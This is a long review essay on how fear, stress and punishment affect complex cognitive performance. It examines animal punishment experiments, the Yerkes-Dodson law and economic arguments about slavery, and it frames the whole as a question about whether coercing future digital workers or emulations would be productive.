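# Effects of fear, stress and punishment on complex cognitive performance

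## The question and its basic terms

Fear, stress and punishment change how well people and animals think, and psychologists have studied these effects for more than a century. Whether performance improves or worsens depends on the task. A frightened person may run faster or watch a doorway more closely, but do worse at finding an error in a long calculation. Complex cognitive performance means performance on tasks like the calculation, in which someone has to hold several things in mind, choose between rules, or drop an approach that has stopped working.

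Schools, armies and employers have a practical interest in the subject. Some philosophers and economists are interested because they want to know how future owners would treat digital minds. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, in *Digital Minds*, define a digital mind as a conscious individual whose psychological states arise from an inorganic computer instead of a brain. They thought the AI systems of the time were unlikely to be conscious, but considered the philosophy too unsettled to dismiss the possibility. A digital worker is an artificial mind, or a software copy of a particular human brain (an emulation), that does economically useful work.

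### The claim and what depends on it

Would fear and pain be effective ways to make digital workers productive? One argument that they would not is that fear and punishment impair complex thinking, which is mostly what digital workers would do. If so, even an owner who cared only about output would have a reason to avoid making them suffer. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, already write and debug software, search documents and draft reports, and nearly all of that is mental work.

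Either step could be wrong. Some digital work is routine, and employers may not want much flexibility even where the work is hard. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) suggests that joyful workers might be more likely to make creative leaps, which most employers might not value. An anxious fixation on finishing the job without mistakes might then be the most productive attitude in most occupations. He claims only that nobody knows this to be false, and he leaves equally open that joyful eagerness is the best state for work.

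Showing some impairment is also not enough to establish the first step. A threat could make a worker try harder but think worse, and an owner would care about the net effect on performance. That performance should be compared with the same worker's under another motive, such as reward or interest, since nobody proposes to leave the worker idle. Whether an artificial mind would share this human weakness is a separate question.

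Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on a scale that vastly exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. Digital minds make such a scale conceivable because software is easy to copy, and copies of a mind that worked in misery would be miserable too. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that a few affordable digital minds could multiply exponentially until hardware or some other constraint stopped them.

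Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, uses the term "incidental" for suffering that nobody need want but that arises as a by-product of an efficient way to reach some other goal. He compares this to factory farming, where cheap production entails miserable conditions for the animals. He adds that evolution's use of pain suggests that learning might be more efficient with negative reward signals. Bostrom argues that the owner of an emulation could adjust its mood directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, so in an unregulated market the happiness of workers would depend on which moods are most productive.

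Competition discourages owners from using fear if the two-step claim is right, but may encourage them to use it if the claim is wrong. The claim offers no protection against the other sources of suffering on Baumann's list, such as sadism, vengeance and experiments on simulated minds.

### Effort and care

The economist Stefano Fenoaltea (1984) addressed a version of this question in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, which distinguishes work that depends mainly on effort from work that depends mainly on care. He argued that pain can extract effort, but the prospect of it also makes workers anxious and therefore careless, so slave owners do better to motivate careful work with rewards.

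Every job takes both effort and care, in varying proportions. Fenoaltea compares the distinction to the one between labour-intensive and capital-intensive production in economics. In one note he describes mines where unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled pick-men at the seam were free. In another he points out that the better arrangement of oars on a galley needed skilled oarsmen, so even rowing was less purely a matter of effort than the stock image of the galley slave suggests.

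Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci reports a similar pattern in ancient Rome in *Slavery and Freedom*. Masters tended to use physical punishment for simple manual tasks and rewards, some large enough for slaves to buy their freedom, for tasks that called for thought and initiative. His model explains this pattern by how easily the master can tell whether a slave has worked, and does not assume that fear harms thinking. When the master can tell easily, threats cost little because a slave who complies never has to be punished, whereas a reward has to be paid every time. In complex work the master often misjudges, so he has to threaten something worse to get the same effect, and he punishes diligent slaves by mistake, which harms people he has invested in training. Past a certain point, rewards become cheaper than punishment.

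The historical record fits the claim being tested but can't establish it. Masters may have spared their skilled slaves because frightened people do careful work badly, because careful work is hard to monitor, or both.

The difference between these explanations matters a great deal for digital workers, because copying might solve the monitoring problem. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) imagined an owner who makes a few dozen copies of an emulated worker, gives them life-or-death incentives, records what they achieve, and then threatens every other copy with horrible pain if it falls short of that record. Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, so the prospect doesn't trouble him. Peter McCluskey objected in a comment on the post that the record would be informative only if tasks were fairly uniform. His objection seems right for research or management, but much less so for work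 made up of thousands of similar tasks. Where Caplan's scheme works, Dari-Mattiacci's reason for sparing the worker largely disappears, and any remaining protection has to come from Fenoaltea's reason, the effect of fear on the mind.

Robin Hanson, the economist whose book *The Age of Em* set off the exchange, took the other side. In a reply on Econlib (2016), he observed that neither today's slaves nor those of Stalinist Russia and Nazi Germany had a reputation for high productivity. In a longer answer, *The Future of Slavery*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he concedes that plantation slaves plausibly did produce more under threat of pain, and that full control through pain might suit some jobs in an economy of emulations. However, most jobs there would be complex, and he judges such control inefficient for those. Dari-Mattiacci cites estimates that slave labour in the American South was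 up to 70 percent more productive than free labour. Economic historians have disputed such figures, but they are a reason not to assume that coercion always fails.

In a later post, Caplan (2016) gave his own reason why owners might seldom need threats. He argued that docile slaves are more profitable because nobody has to spend resources on frightening them, so an owner who could choose which brain to copy would choose a docile one. This argument would hold even if fear did not impair thinking.

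### Punishment, threat and stress

In behavioural psychology, punishment is a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows less frequent. A rat that receives a shock whenever it presses a lever presses less. Negative reinforcement strengthens a behaviour because the behaviour ends or prevents something unpleasant. If pressing the lever switches the shock off, the rat presses more. People often confuse the two in everyday speech. An overseer with a whip uses both, punishing slacking and negatively reinforcing work. Aversive motivation, which means acting to escape or avoid pain, fear or loss, covers both cases.

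A threat is a sign or statement that harm may follow. Some threats are conditional on what the person does ("finish by noon or lose your pay"), and others apply whatever the person does. An owner would use conditional threats. In many laboratory experiments, the volunteer may get an electric shock at any moment, however well the task is going. These experiments measure how fear affects thinking without the incentive that a conditional threat adds, so they help isolate the impairment but poorly predict net output.

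Acute stress is a bodily and mental response to a threat or demand, and it lasts from minutes to hours. Two systems produce it, at different speeds. The faster one acts through the sympathetic nerves, which within seconds speed up the heart and prompt the adrenal glands to release adrenaline. Brain cells also release noradrenaline, a related chemical that alters alertness and attention.

The slower system works through a chain of hormones. The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, signals to the pituitary gland, which signals through the blood to the outer layer of the adrenal glands, which release cortisol. Cortisol in saliva usually peaks about twenty to thirty minutes after the stress begins. Cortisol passes easily into the brain, where some of its effects work by switching genes on and off and can outlast the event by hours. A memory test given two minutes after a fright therefore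 reflects mostly the fast response, while one given half an hour later tests a person whose cortisol is high but whose heart rate may already have slowed.

Chronic stress is repeated or continuous stress over weeks, months or years. It differs from acute stress in more than duration because the body adapts. The cortisol response can weaken or stay raised, and sleep and mood also change. A digital worker under permanent threat would resemble a chronically stressed person more than a volunteer who is stressed for an hour in an experiment.

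### Executive functions and effect sizes

Most experiments on people measure executive functions, the mental processes that control thought and action, rather than complex work itself. Working memory is the small amount of information a mind can hold and manipulate at once, and a typical test asks whether each letter in a stream matches the one two places back. Inhibition is the ability to hold back a habitual response, such as reading the word "red" when the task is to name the blue ink it appears in. Cognitive flexibility is the ability to switch between tasks, rules or ways of seeing a problem. Researchers may test it by changing a card-sorting rule without warning and measuring how long people keep using the old one.

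A programmer hunting a bug uses all of these. She keeps the state of the program in mind, resists the obvious fix, and abandons her theory when the evidence contradicts it. But she also draws on years of knowledge, and she can take notes, rest and try again. If a person's working memory is impaired for ten minutes, their work over a week may suffer less than their working memory did, or more if an early mistake spoils everything built on it.

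Researchers report the size of an impairment in units of standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. For a stressed group and a calm group,

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{stressed}} - M_{\text{calm}}}{s}$$

where each $M$ is a group's average score and $s$ is the standard deviation of the two groups pooled. Hedges' $g$ is the same quantity with a small correction for the fact that small samples exaggerate differences. With twenty people in each group the correction shrinks the figure by about 2 percent. A negative value means that the stressed group did worse, as long as higher scores are better.

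On a test where calm people average 100 points with a standard deviation of 15, $g = -0.3$ means that the stressed group averages 95.5. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, the two distributions overlap by about 88 percent, and about 38 percent of stressed people score above the calm average. If one person is chosen at random from each group, the calm person scores higher about 58 percent of the time. This difference would be hard to notice in a single worker.

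The effect of stress looks larger at the top of the range. About 23 in 1,000 calm people score above 130, compared with about 11 in 1,000 stressed people, so an employer who depends on exceptional performances would lose about half of them.

How much output is lost at a given effect size depends on how much workers' output varies. An effect size of $-0.3$ lowers average output by 3 percent if the standard deviation is 10 percent of the average, and by 12 percent if it is 40 percent. An owner might accept the smaller loss in exchange for longer hours.

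### Feeling, signal and threat

Discussions of suffering in digital minds easily confuse an unpleasant feeling with a signal that something has gone wrong, or with a threat that someone uses as an incentive. A person who touches a hot stove gets the feeling and the signal together, but each can occur without the other. A failed software test signals an error, presumably without causing any pain, and a headache may hurt without giving the sufferer any useful information. A penalty clause in a contract can shape a firm's conduct for years without anyone feeling afraid or ever paying the penalty.

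Moral concern is mainly about the feeling. *How to deal with risks of AI suffering* (2023) treats suffering as conscious experience that feels bad, at least when it feels bad enough. An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) adds that a state with negative value becomes suffering only when the system includes it in its model of itself, so that it represents its own preferences as frustrated. A number that lowers a game-playing program's score doesn't obviously meet either description.

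Baumann's remark about negative reward signals is thus primarily about learning. It bears on suffering only with his added premise that a sufficiently advanced learner might be able to suffer. Bostrom allows that later artificial agents may instead run on motivation systems with no close counterpart to pleasure and pain. Even a signal that does hurt may hurt more than its function requires, and a designer of minds would not have to copy the intensity of human pain. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that human pain is so intense because an animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal affects its reproduction as much.

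The claim being tested is about threats. Proof that every learner needs some way to detect mistakes would not refute it, because a worker can get error messages without being afraid of them.

### Why the kinds of evidence stay apart

No single kind of study tests the whole claim, which concerns capable minds doing hard work under a serious threat for a long time. Experimenters have given animals severe and inescapable shocks, but mostly during simple tasks. Human volunteers can do harder tasks, but only under threats mild enough for an ethics committee to approve. Studies of anxious or chronically stressed people cover lasting fear, but researchers did not randomly assign people to these conditions, and the misfortunes that frightened them may also have harmed their thinking in other ways. Workplace studies cover real work, but frightening managers may also be incompetent, which makes the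 effects of fear hard to separate from those of bad management. Learning programs receive penalties but are not known to feel anything, and language models have learned from human writing how frightened people behave, so they may be imitating that behavior.

Averaging results across such different studies would give a number with no clear meaning. Agreement between two kinds of study is good evidence when their weaknesses differ, and disagreement may show which factor harms performance: the strength of the threat, its duration, the lack of control, or the difficulty of the task. Animal experiments are the natural place to start because they are the only studies in which researchers have varied the severity of punishment over a wide range and observed the effect on behaviour.

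## Animal experiments on punishment

In the standard experiment on punishment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then adds an unpleasant consequence to pressing, usually a brief electric shock through the floor, and counts how often the rat still presses. From the 1930s to the 1960s, psychologists used experiments like this to argue about whether punishment erases a habit or only suppresses it. If it only suppresses the habit, anyone who manages workers by punishment has to keep punishing them.

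### Suppression and recovery

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner published the best-known early experiment in 1938. As Mayer and de Carvalho Neto (2016) describe it in *A Systematic Replication of Skinner (1938) Using a Hot Air Blast*, he trained eight hungry rats to press a lever, giving them food for the first press after each four-minute interval, and then stopped the food. Without food, rats gradually stop pressing, which psychologists call extinction. For half the rats, every press in the first ten minutes of extinction made the lever spring back and slap the forepaw. These rats pressed less while the slapping lasted. When it ended, their pressing increased sharply, and after two sessions of two hours each they had pressed about as many times in total as the others.

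Skinner had previously treated punishment as the mirror image of reward. Colombo dos Santos and de Carvalho Neto (2019), in *B. F. Skinner's evolving views of punishment*, trace his change of mind to an idea he called the reserve, a stock of responses that reward builds up and the animal uses up after the food stops. The slapped rats seemed to have used up their whole stock, only later. In the second part of this history, dos Santos and de Carvalho Neto (2020) explain that Skinner had dropped the reserve by 1950 because rats that earn food only now and then keep pressing for longer than the idea predicted. But he kept the conclusion about punishment, and his 1953 textbook, *Science and Human Behavior*, still taught that punishment reduces a tendency only temporarily.

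Mayer and de Carvalho Neto repeated the experiment with six rats, using a five-second blast from a hair dryer as punishment. In the first ten minutes the punished rats averaged 14 presses and the unpunished rats 80. Over both sessions the averages were 649 and 652. The close match is partly luck, since each group had only three rats and the punished rats' totals ranged from 451 to 836. Each punished rat received only 11 to 16 blasts, and Mayer and de Carvalho Neto suspect that the rats were still reacting to the noise and heat and had not yet learned what caused them. They contrast this with a 1967 experiment by Boe and Church, who used electric shocks of several strengths. The shocked rats pressed less even at the weakest setting, and the suppression remained after nine hours of extinction. The full recovery Skinner observed may therefore be typical only of mild, brief punishment.

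William Estes, who worked with Skinner, tried stronger punishment in a series of experiments published in 1944, which *Outline of a Theory of Punishment* (Estes, 1967) reviews. In one experiment, two groups of rats were trained for an hour to press a lever for food, and a third group was trained for five hours. Estes then stopped the food for all three groups and, for forty minutes, shocked the five-hour group and one of the one-hour groups for every press. Over the next four days, without shocks, the punished rats began pressing more often again. The punished one-hour group returned to the level of the unshocked rats, and the five-hour group exceeded it, though its longer training may explain that. If punishment only sped up extinction, both groups should have kept pressing less, so Estes inferred that the shocks had added a separate, temporary effect.

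In another experiment, Estes punished rats for ten minutes, then put some of them back in the box for two hours with the levers removed. When he returned the levers, these rats' pressing recovered much faster than that of rats that had stayed out of the box. They could not have learned anything new about pressing while the levers were gone, so they had probably lost some of their fear of the box. Estes also found that shocks delivered at regular intervals, whatever the rat was doing, suppressed pressing in much the same way. He concluded that punishment works mostly by frightening the animal, though he acknowledged that long and severe punishment could delay recovery indefinitely.

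Later work supports the idea that the habit survives punishment. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018) reviews experiments in which rats learned to press a lever in one box and were punished for it in a second. They stopped pressing in the second box, but started again when they were returned to the first or moved to a third.

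### Conditioned suppression

Estes got the idea of fear from an experiment he had published with Skinner in 1941. While rats pressed a lever for food, a tone occasionally came on and ended in a shock they could not prevent. After several pairings, they pressed much less during the tone, which psychologists call conditioned suppression. The rats got less food and still received the shock, so this is a clear case of fear lowering output for no benefit.

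Researchers usually measure the effect with a suppression ratio,

$$r = \frac{D}{D + B}$$

where $D$ is the number of presses during the signal and $B$ is the number in an equally long period just before it. A rat that ignores the signal scores 0.5, and one that stops completely scores 0. Suppose a rat presses 40 times in the two minutes before a two-minute tone and 10 times during it. Its ratio is 10/(10 + 40) = 0.2, which corresponds to a 75 percent fall in output. A rat that slowed to half its normal rate would score 0.33.

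The effect depends on the strength of the shock. Annau (1960) compared five levels of up to 2.91 milliamperes. The lowest produced no suppression. Rats that received 0.49 milliamperes pressed far less during the signal at first, then partly returned to normal. With stronger shocks, suppression developed faster and took longer to disappear.

By 1967 Estes had noticed that a signal for shock slows a rat pressing for food but can speed up a rat pressing to avoid shocks. A worker under threat is more like the second rat. So although conditioned suppression is good evidence that fear interferes with work done for a reward, it is poor evidence that fear would interfere with work done out of fear.

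### Whether Estes's shocks were signals

Estes had introduced the shocks just as he withdrew the food. Nathan Azrin and William Holz, in a 1966 chapter that became a standard review of the subject, suggested that Estes's rats might have learned to treat a shock as a sign that pressing the lever no longer produced food. When the shocks stopped, that sign was gone, and the rats would have had reason to try the lever again. If so, the recovery is weak evidence about whether punishment can have a lasting effect.

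In *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*, Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023) tested the suggestion. Three groups of rats went through four phases, with food available only in the first.

| Group | Phase 1 (food) | Phase 2 (no food) | Phase 3 (no food) | Phase 4 (no food) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | shock | shock | no shock | no shock |
| B | shock | no shock | shock | no shock |
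| C | no shock | shock | no shock | no shock |

Group C repeated Estes's arrangement. Groups A and B had received food and shocks together, so they had no reason to take a shock as a sign that the food had stopped. The researchers found some evidence that shocks acted as signals in group C, but every other change in pressing seemed to come from the start or end of something painful. Azrin and Holz were therefore partly right about the flaw in Estes's procedure, but the temporary effect of punishment does not depend on it.

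Shahan and colleagues nevertheless reject the larger conclusion that punishment is a weaker or less direct process than reward. They argue that this conclusion relied on a mistaken belief that reward strengthens behaviour directly. The effects of punishment fade when the consequences change, but so do the effects of reward, as when rats stop pressing a lever some time after the food stops.

### Intensity, immediacy and schedule

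Azrin and Holz concluded that punishment suppresses behaviour most when it is intense from the start, follows the behaviour immediately and follows it every time. Other evidence largely supports their conclusion about intensity. Solomon (1964) had earlier described the effects of shocks from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes on rats, cats and dogs. The weakest shocks only arouse the animal or serve as a cue, and somewhat stronger ones suppress behaviour temporarily. According to Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues, moderate punishment suppresses behaviour partially and sometimes becomes less effective as the animal gets used to it, while severe punishment can stop the behaviour completely and permanently. Raising the intensity gradually produces less suppression because the animal adapts.

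The immediacy and schedule of a punishment both affect how easily an animal can tell what caused it. A rat learns to connect a shock with pressing a lever more effectively when the shock follows every press, or every fixed number of presses, than when the schedule is less regular. If a tone sounds between the press and the shock, the rat is slower to learn to hold back, because the tone predicts the shock better than the press does. In much complex work, it would be hard to punish mistakes this promptly and consistently. A programmer's mistake may be discovered weeks after she makes it, and by then she has done many other things that the punishment might seem to be for. Automatic checking could shorten the delay for some errors, but not for a bad design whose faults appear only in use.

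### The effect of an alternative

Azrin and Holz also reported that even mild punishment can eliminate a behaviour if the animal has another way to earn the same reward. Suppose a lever gives a rat food worth 10 units an hour, but also shocks that reduce that benefit by 6. If the rat has only that lever, it keeps pressing because it is still 4 units better off than if it did nothing. If a second lever gives the same food without shocks, the rat gains 6 units by switching, because it can now avoid the shocks without going hungry. In *Brief light as a practical aversive stimulus for the albino rat*, Barker, Sanabria and colleagues (2010) punished presses on one of two food levers with bright light, which rats dislike. The rats moved to the other lever, although their total pressing also fell.

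Psychologists often say that punishment does not teach alternatives. This is true in the sense that punishment marks one action as harmful without showing the animal what to do instead, so it may groom, explore or sit still. Reward identifies the action to repeat. How much this matters depends on the number of options. With two options, punishing the wrong one is as informative as rewarding the right one. If a problem has a thousand plausible solutions and only one works, punishing a failed attempt eliminates one and leaves 999. Most hard mental work is like the second case, so punishment alone would guide it poorly even if it caused no fear. An owner could add instructions, corrections or rewards, but the learning would then come from those rather than from the punishment.

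### The alleged side effects

The behaviour analyst Murray Sidman argued in his 1989 book *Coercion and Its Fallout* that punishment does collateral damage. A common worry is that it suppresses far more than the behaviour it is aimed at. When rats have two food levers and are shocked for pressing only one of them, they often press both less early in training. The drop on the safe lever accompanies freezing, a typical sign of fear in rats. With more training, the fear usually fades and the rats avoid only the lever that brings the shock. Dinsmoor (1952), in *A discrimination based on punishment*, alternated five minutes of punishment with five minutes of safety. His rats pressed at different rates in the two periods, even the four that had no light to signal when it was safe. Punishment can therefore suppress behaviour generally, but this effect need not last when the punishment is predictable.

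Sidman also expected punished individuals to put their effort into escape and avoidance. Hiding a mistake at work would be one way to avoid punishment. However, Estes pointed out that shocks that suppress lever pressing almost at once often fail to teach a rat a specific act that would avoid them.

Some of the evidence on aggression comes from experiments in which two rats in the same cage fight when they are shocked through the floor. The shocks do not usually depend on what the rats have done, so the experiments show that pain can provoke attacks even when it is not a punishment. Animals may also attack when an expected reward fails to arrive.

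He was concerned that people who punish become frightening themselves, so that their presence alone suppresses behaviour. The basic mechanism is well established. If a tone has come before shocks, an experimenter can punish lever pressing with the tone alone. Fear of a signal also tends to fade more slowly than the effect of punishment on a particular act, so a supervisor might remain frightening after the punishments had ended.

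Fontes and Shahan (2021), in *Punishment and its putative fallout*, re-examined the data on Sidman's list of side effects, which also includes countercontrol (resistance by the person under control). They consider his concerns reasonable but find little strong evidence that the problems are inevitable, long-lasting or specific to punishment. They say that predicting when side effects will occur will require more data and better theories. The review weakens any argument that punishment always backfires, but an owner can't conclude from it that a particular regime of punishment would be free of these effects.

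### Fear and knowledge of the cause

Estes believed that fear explained most of the effects of punishment. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues argue that an animal can learn two separate things from the same shocks: that a place or signal predicts pain, and that a particular action causes it. The first makes the animal afraid whenever it encounters that place or signal, which disrupts whatever it is doing. The second gives it a reason to avoid that action and carry on with everything else.

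Blocking experiments indicate that rats distinguish a signal that shock is coming whatever they do from a signal that pressing a lever will bring a shock. If a rat already knows that a light predicts shock, and the experimenter then presents the light and a tone together before each shock, the rat learns little about the tone, because the tone adds no information. This effect, called blocking, also occurs when both signals mean that pressing will bring a shock. But neither kind of signal blocks learning about the other kind.

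Rats can take a long time to learn that pressing a lever causes a shock. Mayer and de Carvalho Neto cite a 1975 study by Bolles and colleagues in which shocks depended on lever presses when a light was on, but came regardless of what the rats did when it was off. The rats needed more than thirty sessions before they behaved differently with the light on than with it off. Once a rat has made the connection, it shows few bodily signs of fear. It may start to reach for the lever and then pull back.

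This complicates the claim that fear makes coercion unproductive. A worker who knew exactly which acts brought punishment, and could easily avoid them, might spend little time afraid. Fear would then do little harm to the worker's thinking, although the threat would still control what the worker did. The unpredictable threats in many human laboratory studies are more like the tone in Estes and Skinner's experiment than like punishment that a person can predict and avoid.

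Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues discuss a large group of rats in which some animals stopped pressing when punished with a shock of constant strength and others largely did not. Later research with rats, *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, attributes the difference to a failure to learn which action brought the punishment, rather than to minding the shock less or wanting the reward more. A reviewer cautioned that the rats were hungry and had learned to work for food long before any punishment began, so other causes might matter more in other circumstances. If the explanation is right, some of those who keep offending suffer the full punishment without learning anything useful from it, and telling them what they did wrong might achieve more than punishing them again.

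### What lever pressing reveals about thinking

Experiments with levers can reveal some reasoning. In *Associative foundation of causal learning in rats*, Polack, McConnell and Miller (2012) let rats make a harmless sound by their own actions and later paired that sound with something unpleasant. The rats then avoided actions that might produce the sound. They had apparently combined two things they had learned separately, that the action makes the sound and that the sound predicts something unpleasant.

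The rate of pressing, however, is a poor measure of how well an animal thinks, because a rat that stops pressing when it hurts has learned correctly. Dunham (1971), in *Punishment*, argued that researchers should record several kinds of behaviour at once, since a count of presses doesn't show what the animal does instead. In the hair-dryer experiments, for example, rats may have stopped pressing because they were stretched out on the floor or sniffing at the ceiling, which would reduce pressing without impairing memory or judgement.

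Skinner and Estes also punished rats for working, whereas an owner would punish idleness or mistakes, so their results do not show what happens to a rat that must work well to stay safe. Their task also had no wrong answers, because a rat with a single lever can only press it more or less often. To test whether pain makes an animal think worse, an experimenter has to give it a problem it can get wrong and vary both the pain and the difficulty.

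## Animal experiments on task difficulty and inescapable shock

In *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, Yerkes and Dodson (1908) trained forty "dancing mice", a strain named for its habit of whirling in circles, to enter a white box and avoid a black one. A mouse got an electric shock from wires on the floor if it started into the black box, and could walk through the white box to its nest. The researchers kept changing which side the white box was on, so a mouse could not succeed by always turning left or right. Each mouse took ten tests every morning until it had gone three days without a mistake. Its score was the number of tests it had taken before the mistakes stopped.

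### Shock strength and difficulty in mice

Yerkes and Dodson expected animals to learn faster with stronger shocks, up to the point of injury. But on their first version of the task, a medium shock worked better than a weak or a strong one. To save time, they made the choice easier, mainly by darkening the black box, and the strongest shock then worked best. They suspected that difficulty explained the contradiction, so they made the boxes hard to tell apart, and a fairly weak shock worked best.

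Yerkes and Dodson reported the following average scores. Lower numbers mean faster learning, and the shock strengths are in the units of their instrument.

| Shock strength | Easy (4 mice per shock) | Medium (4 mice per shock) | Hard (2 mice per shock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125–135 | 82.5 | more than 187 | 255 |
| 195 | 65 | – | 120 |
| 255 | 50 | – | 155 |
| 300 | – | 80 | – |
| 375 | 55 | – | 195 |
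| 420 | 42.5 | – | – |
| 500 | – | 155 | – |

Mice learned slowest with the weakest shock at every level of difficulty. Even on the hard version, mice that received 375 units learned faster than mice that received 135. An owner who took these figures at face value would still punish hard work, but less severely than easy work. No group worked for food, so the experiment didn't test whether a reward would have worked better than any of the shocks.

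According to Yerkes and Dodson, the strongly shocked mice chose as quickly as the others, but with less care and certainty. This is close to what Fenoaltea said about slaves. But the daily scores show that on the medium version, the strong shock reduced mistakes faster at first. Mice that received it made about 16 mistakes each in their first fifty tests, compared with about 21 for those that received the medium shock. The strongly shocked mice then kept making occasional mistakes for much longer, needing 130 to 200 tests to stop altogether, compared with 70 to 90 for the others. So the medium shock was clearly better for eliminating mistakes, but an owner who wanted quick improvement and could tolerate a few errors might have preferred the strong one.

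### Doubts about the experiment

Yerkes and Dodson tested two mice at each shock level on the hard version, so one slow mouse could have moved the peak. *Cognitive, Endocrine and Mechanistic Perspectives on Non-Linear Relationships* points out that their paper has no statistical analysis and that its smallest groups are far below modern standards. Yerkes and Dodson also used 500 units of shock on the medium version but stopped at 420 on the easy one, for fear of injuring the mice, so a strong enough shock might have slowed learning there as well.

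Clark (1971) reports in *The effects of punishment intensity and stimulus characteristics on discriminative escape conditioning* that Annau (1963) and Brown (1965) later re-examined the results with modern statistics and found no reliable difference between the best shock strengths for different levels of difficulty. Only one of the three versions showed a reliable inverted U, with performance best at a middle shock strength. Shock strength had no reliable effect on performance in the other two.

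"Difficulty" also had a narrow meaning in this experiment. The hard version strained the mouse's eyesight, but the rule it had to learn stayed the same. A mouse never had to hold several facts in mind or give up a rule that had stopped working. *Arousal state affects perceptual decision-making by modulating hierarchical sensory processing*, a 2022 study of a computer model of vision, gives some reason to think this matters. When images were harder to recognise, the model did best at a lower level of simulated arousal, much as Yerkes and Dodson's mice did best with a weaker shock. Making the task harder by adding more possible answers did not have this effect. Programming is hard for reasons that have little to do with eyesight, so even a perfect replication of the mouse experiment would be weak evidence about programmers.

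### Broadhurst's rats and other tests

The British psychologist P. L. Broadhurst published the best-known replication in 1957. His rats had to swim through an underwater maze and choose between two exits that differed in brightness. To vary how badly they wanted to get out, he held them underwater for up to eight seconds before letting them go. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* (Diamond, Campbell and colleagues, 2007) describes the result as confirming Yerkes and Dodson. Rats with an easy choice learned quickly after the longest delay, while rats with a harder choice did best after an intermediate one.

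Clark's reading is less favourable. Broadhurst had found a statistical interaction: the effect of the wait depended on the difficulty of the choice. But as Annau and Brown pointed out, this interaction arose because one group had a clear peak, while the length of the wait made no reliable difference in the other two. Without a peak in those two groups, the results can't show that the peak moved as the choice got harder. Broadhurst's experiment is therefore decent evidence that desperation can harm learning on some tasks, but not that the best level of desperation falls steadily as tasks get harder.

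In other animal experiments, stronger shocks improved learning (Cole, 1911) or worsened it (Hammes, 1956; Annau, 1963). Clark noticed that the shock served a different purpose in the last two experiments than in the rest. Annau's rats were in pain from the start of each trial until they chose the right door, and Annau varied the strength of that pain. Cole, like Yerkes and Dodson, used shock as a penalty for wrong choices. Clark suggested that pain during the task disrupts performance while a penalty for mistakes improves it, and that an inverted U might appear when an experimenter increases both together.

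Experiments with food support half of this suggestion. Rats that get food for a right choice and a shock for a wrong one learn faster as the shock gets stronger. If Clark was right, an owner would do better to keep workers comfortable and threaten them with pain for mistakes than to hurt them until they finished. In practice the distinction may be less clear, because a worker who dreads a penalty is uncomfortable long before receiving it.

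Some of the benefit of a penalty may come from the information it provides rather than the pain. In 1934 Muenzinger found that rats learned to choose between light and dark faster if they got a shock as well as food for choosing correctly. The pain can't have discouraged wrong choices, since those brought no shock. Fowler and Wischner later argued that a shock also makes the two options easier to tell apart by giving one of them a distinctive feature. In a harder task, mild shocks for correct choices sped up learning and strong ones slowed it down.

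Clark's own experiments with rats produced an inverted U under some conditions. The best strength of punishment seemed to depend more on which features of the two options stood out than on how difficult the choice was. He thought difficulty probably played some part, but that the existing evidence could not show what part.

### From a habit in mice to a law of arousal

Yerkes and Dodson wrote about habits and stimuli, not about stress or about arousal in its modern sense of general alertness or excitement. Teigen (2017), in *En artikkel for alle årstider*, traces how the "Yerkes-Dodson law" came to be about both. Up to the 1940s, the few psychologists who cited their paper took it to show that there is a best level of punishment, drive or motivation. In 1955, the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that people perform poorly when the brain's arousal is very low or very high. He drew this relationship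 as a single inverted U and did not mention Yerkes and Dodson's experiments on mice.

Later authors attached Yerkes and Dodson's names to Hebb's curve, which implies that strong arousal harms performance on every task. As Diamond and colleagues explain, this lost the most interesting part of the 1908 finding, that strong arousal harms performance only when the task is hard. That finding would also be a reason not to frighten or punish digital workers, if most of their work is hard.

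Teigen's main complaint, first made in a 1994 article, is that psychologists adapted the law to whatever concepts were in fashion. They have described the cause as shock, motivation, anxiety or stress, and the effect as learning, memory, coping or quality of work. This makes the law almost impossible to refute. If people perform better under more pressure, a defender can say they had not yet reached the peak, and if they perform worse, that they had passed it. Hancock joked that the inverted U "never saw a data set it could not explain". Teigen found that most of the more than 200 works citing his article used it to support the law it criticised.

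Managers have also adopted the Yerkes-Dodson law. *From law to folklore* (Corbett, 2015) examined how a speculative experiment on animals became a rule about stress at work, and found the evidence inadequate. Employers who cite the law to justify moderate stress are relying mostly on a curve that Yerkes and Dodson did not draw.

Diamond and colleagues agree that textbooks misrepresent the law, but they defend the original version. They argue that if strong emotion damaged all mental performance, people would not remember frightening events vividly for decades. They connect the effect of difficulty to psychologist J. A. Easterbrook's proposal that strong emotion reduces the number of cues an animal or person uses. Using fewer cues helps when one is enough, because the others are distractions, and hurts when the task requires several. The proposal also lets researchers define a task's difficulty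 by the number of cues it requires, without first seeing who does badly.

Recent research supports the single inverted U in a limited setting. The University of Amsterdam's *Peak performance* (2024) reports a study in which people made decisions about images and sounds while researchers measured their pupil size, a sign of arousal. They did best at middle levels of arousal. *Adaptive arousal regulation* (2025) cites similar results in mice. But arousal in the Amsterdam study fluctuated on its own, from drowsiness to high alertness, and nobody threatened the participants. The study gives an owner a reason to keep workers alert, which doesn't require frightening them.

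### Very large rewards

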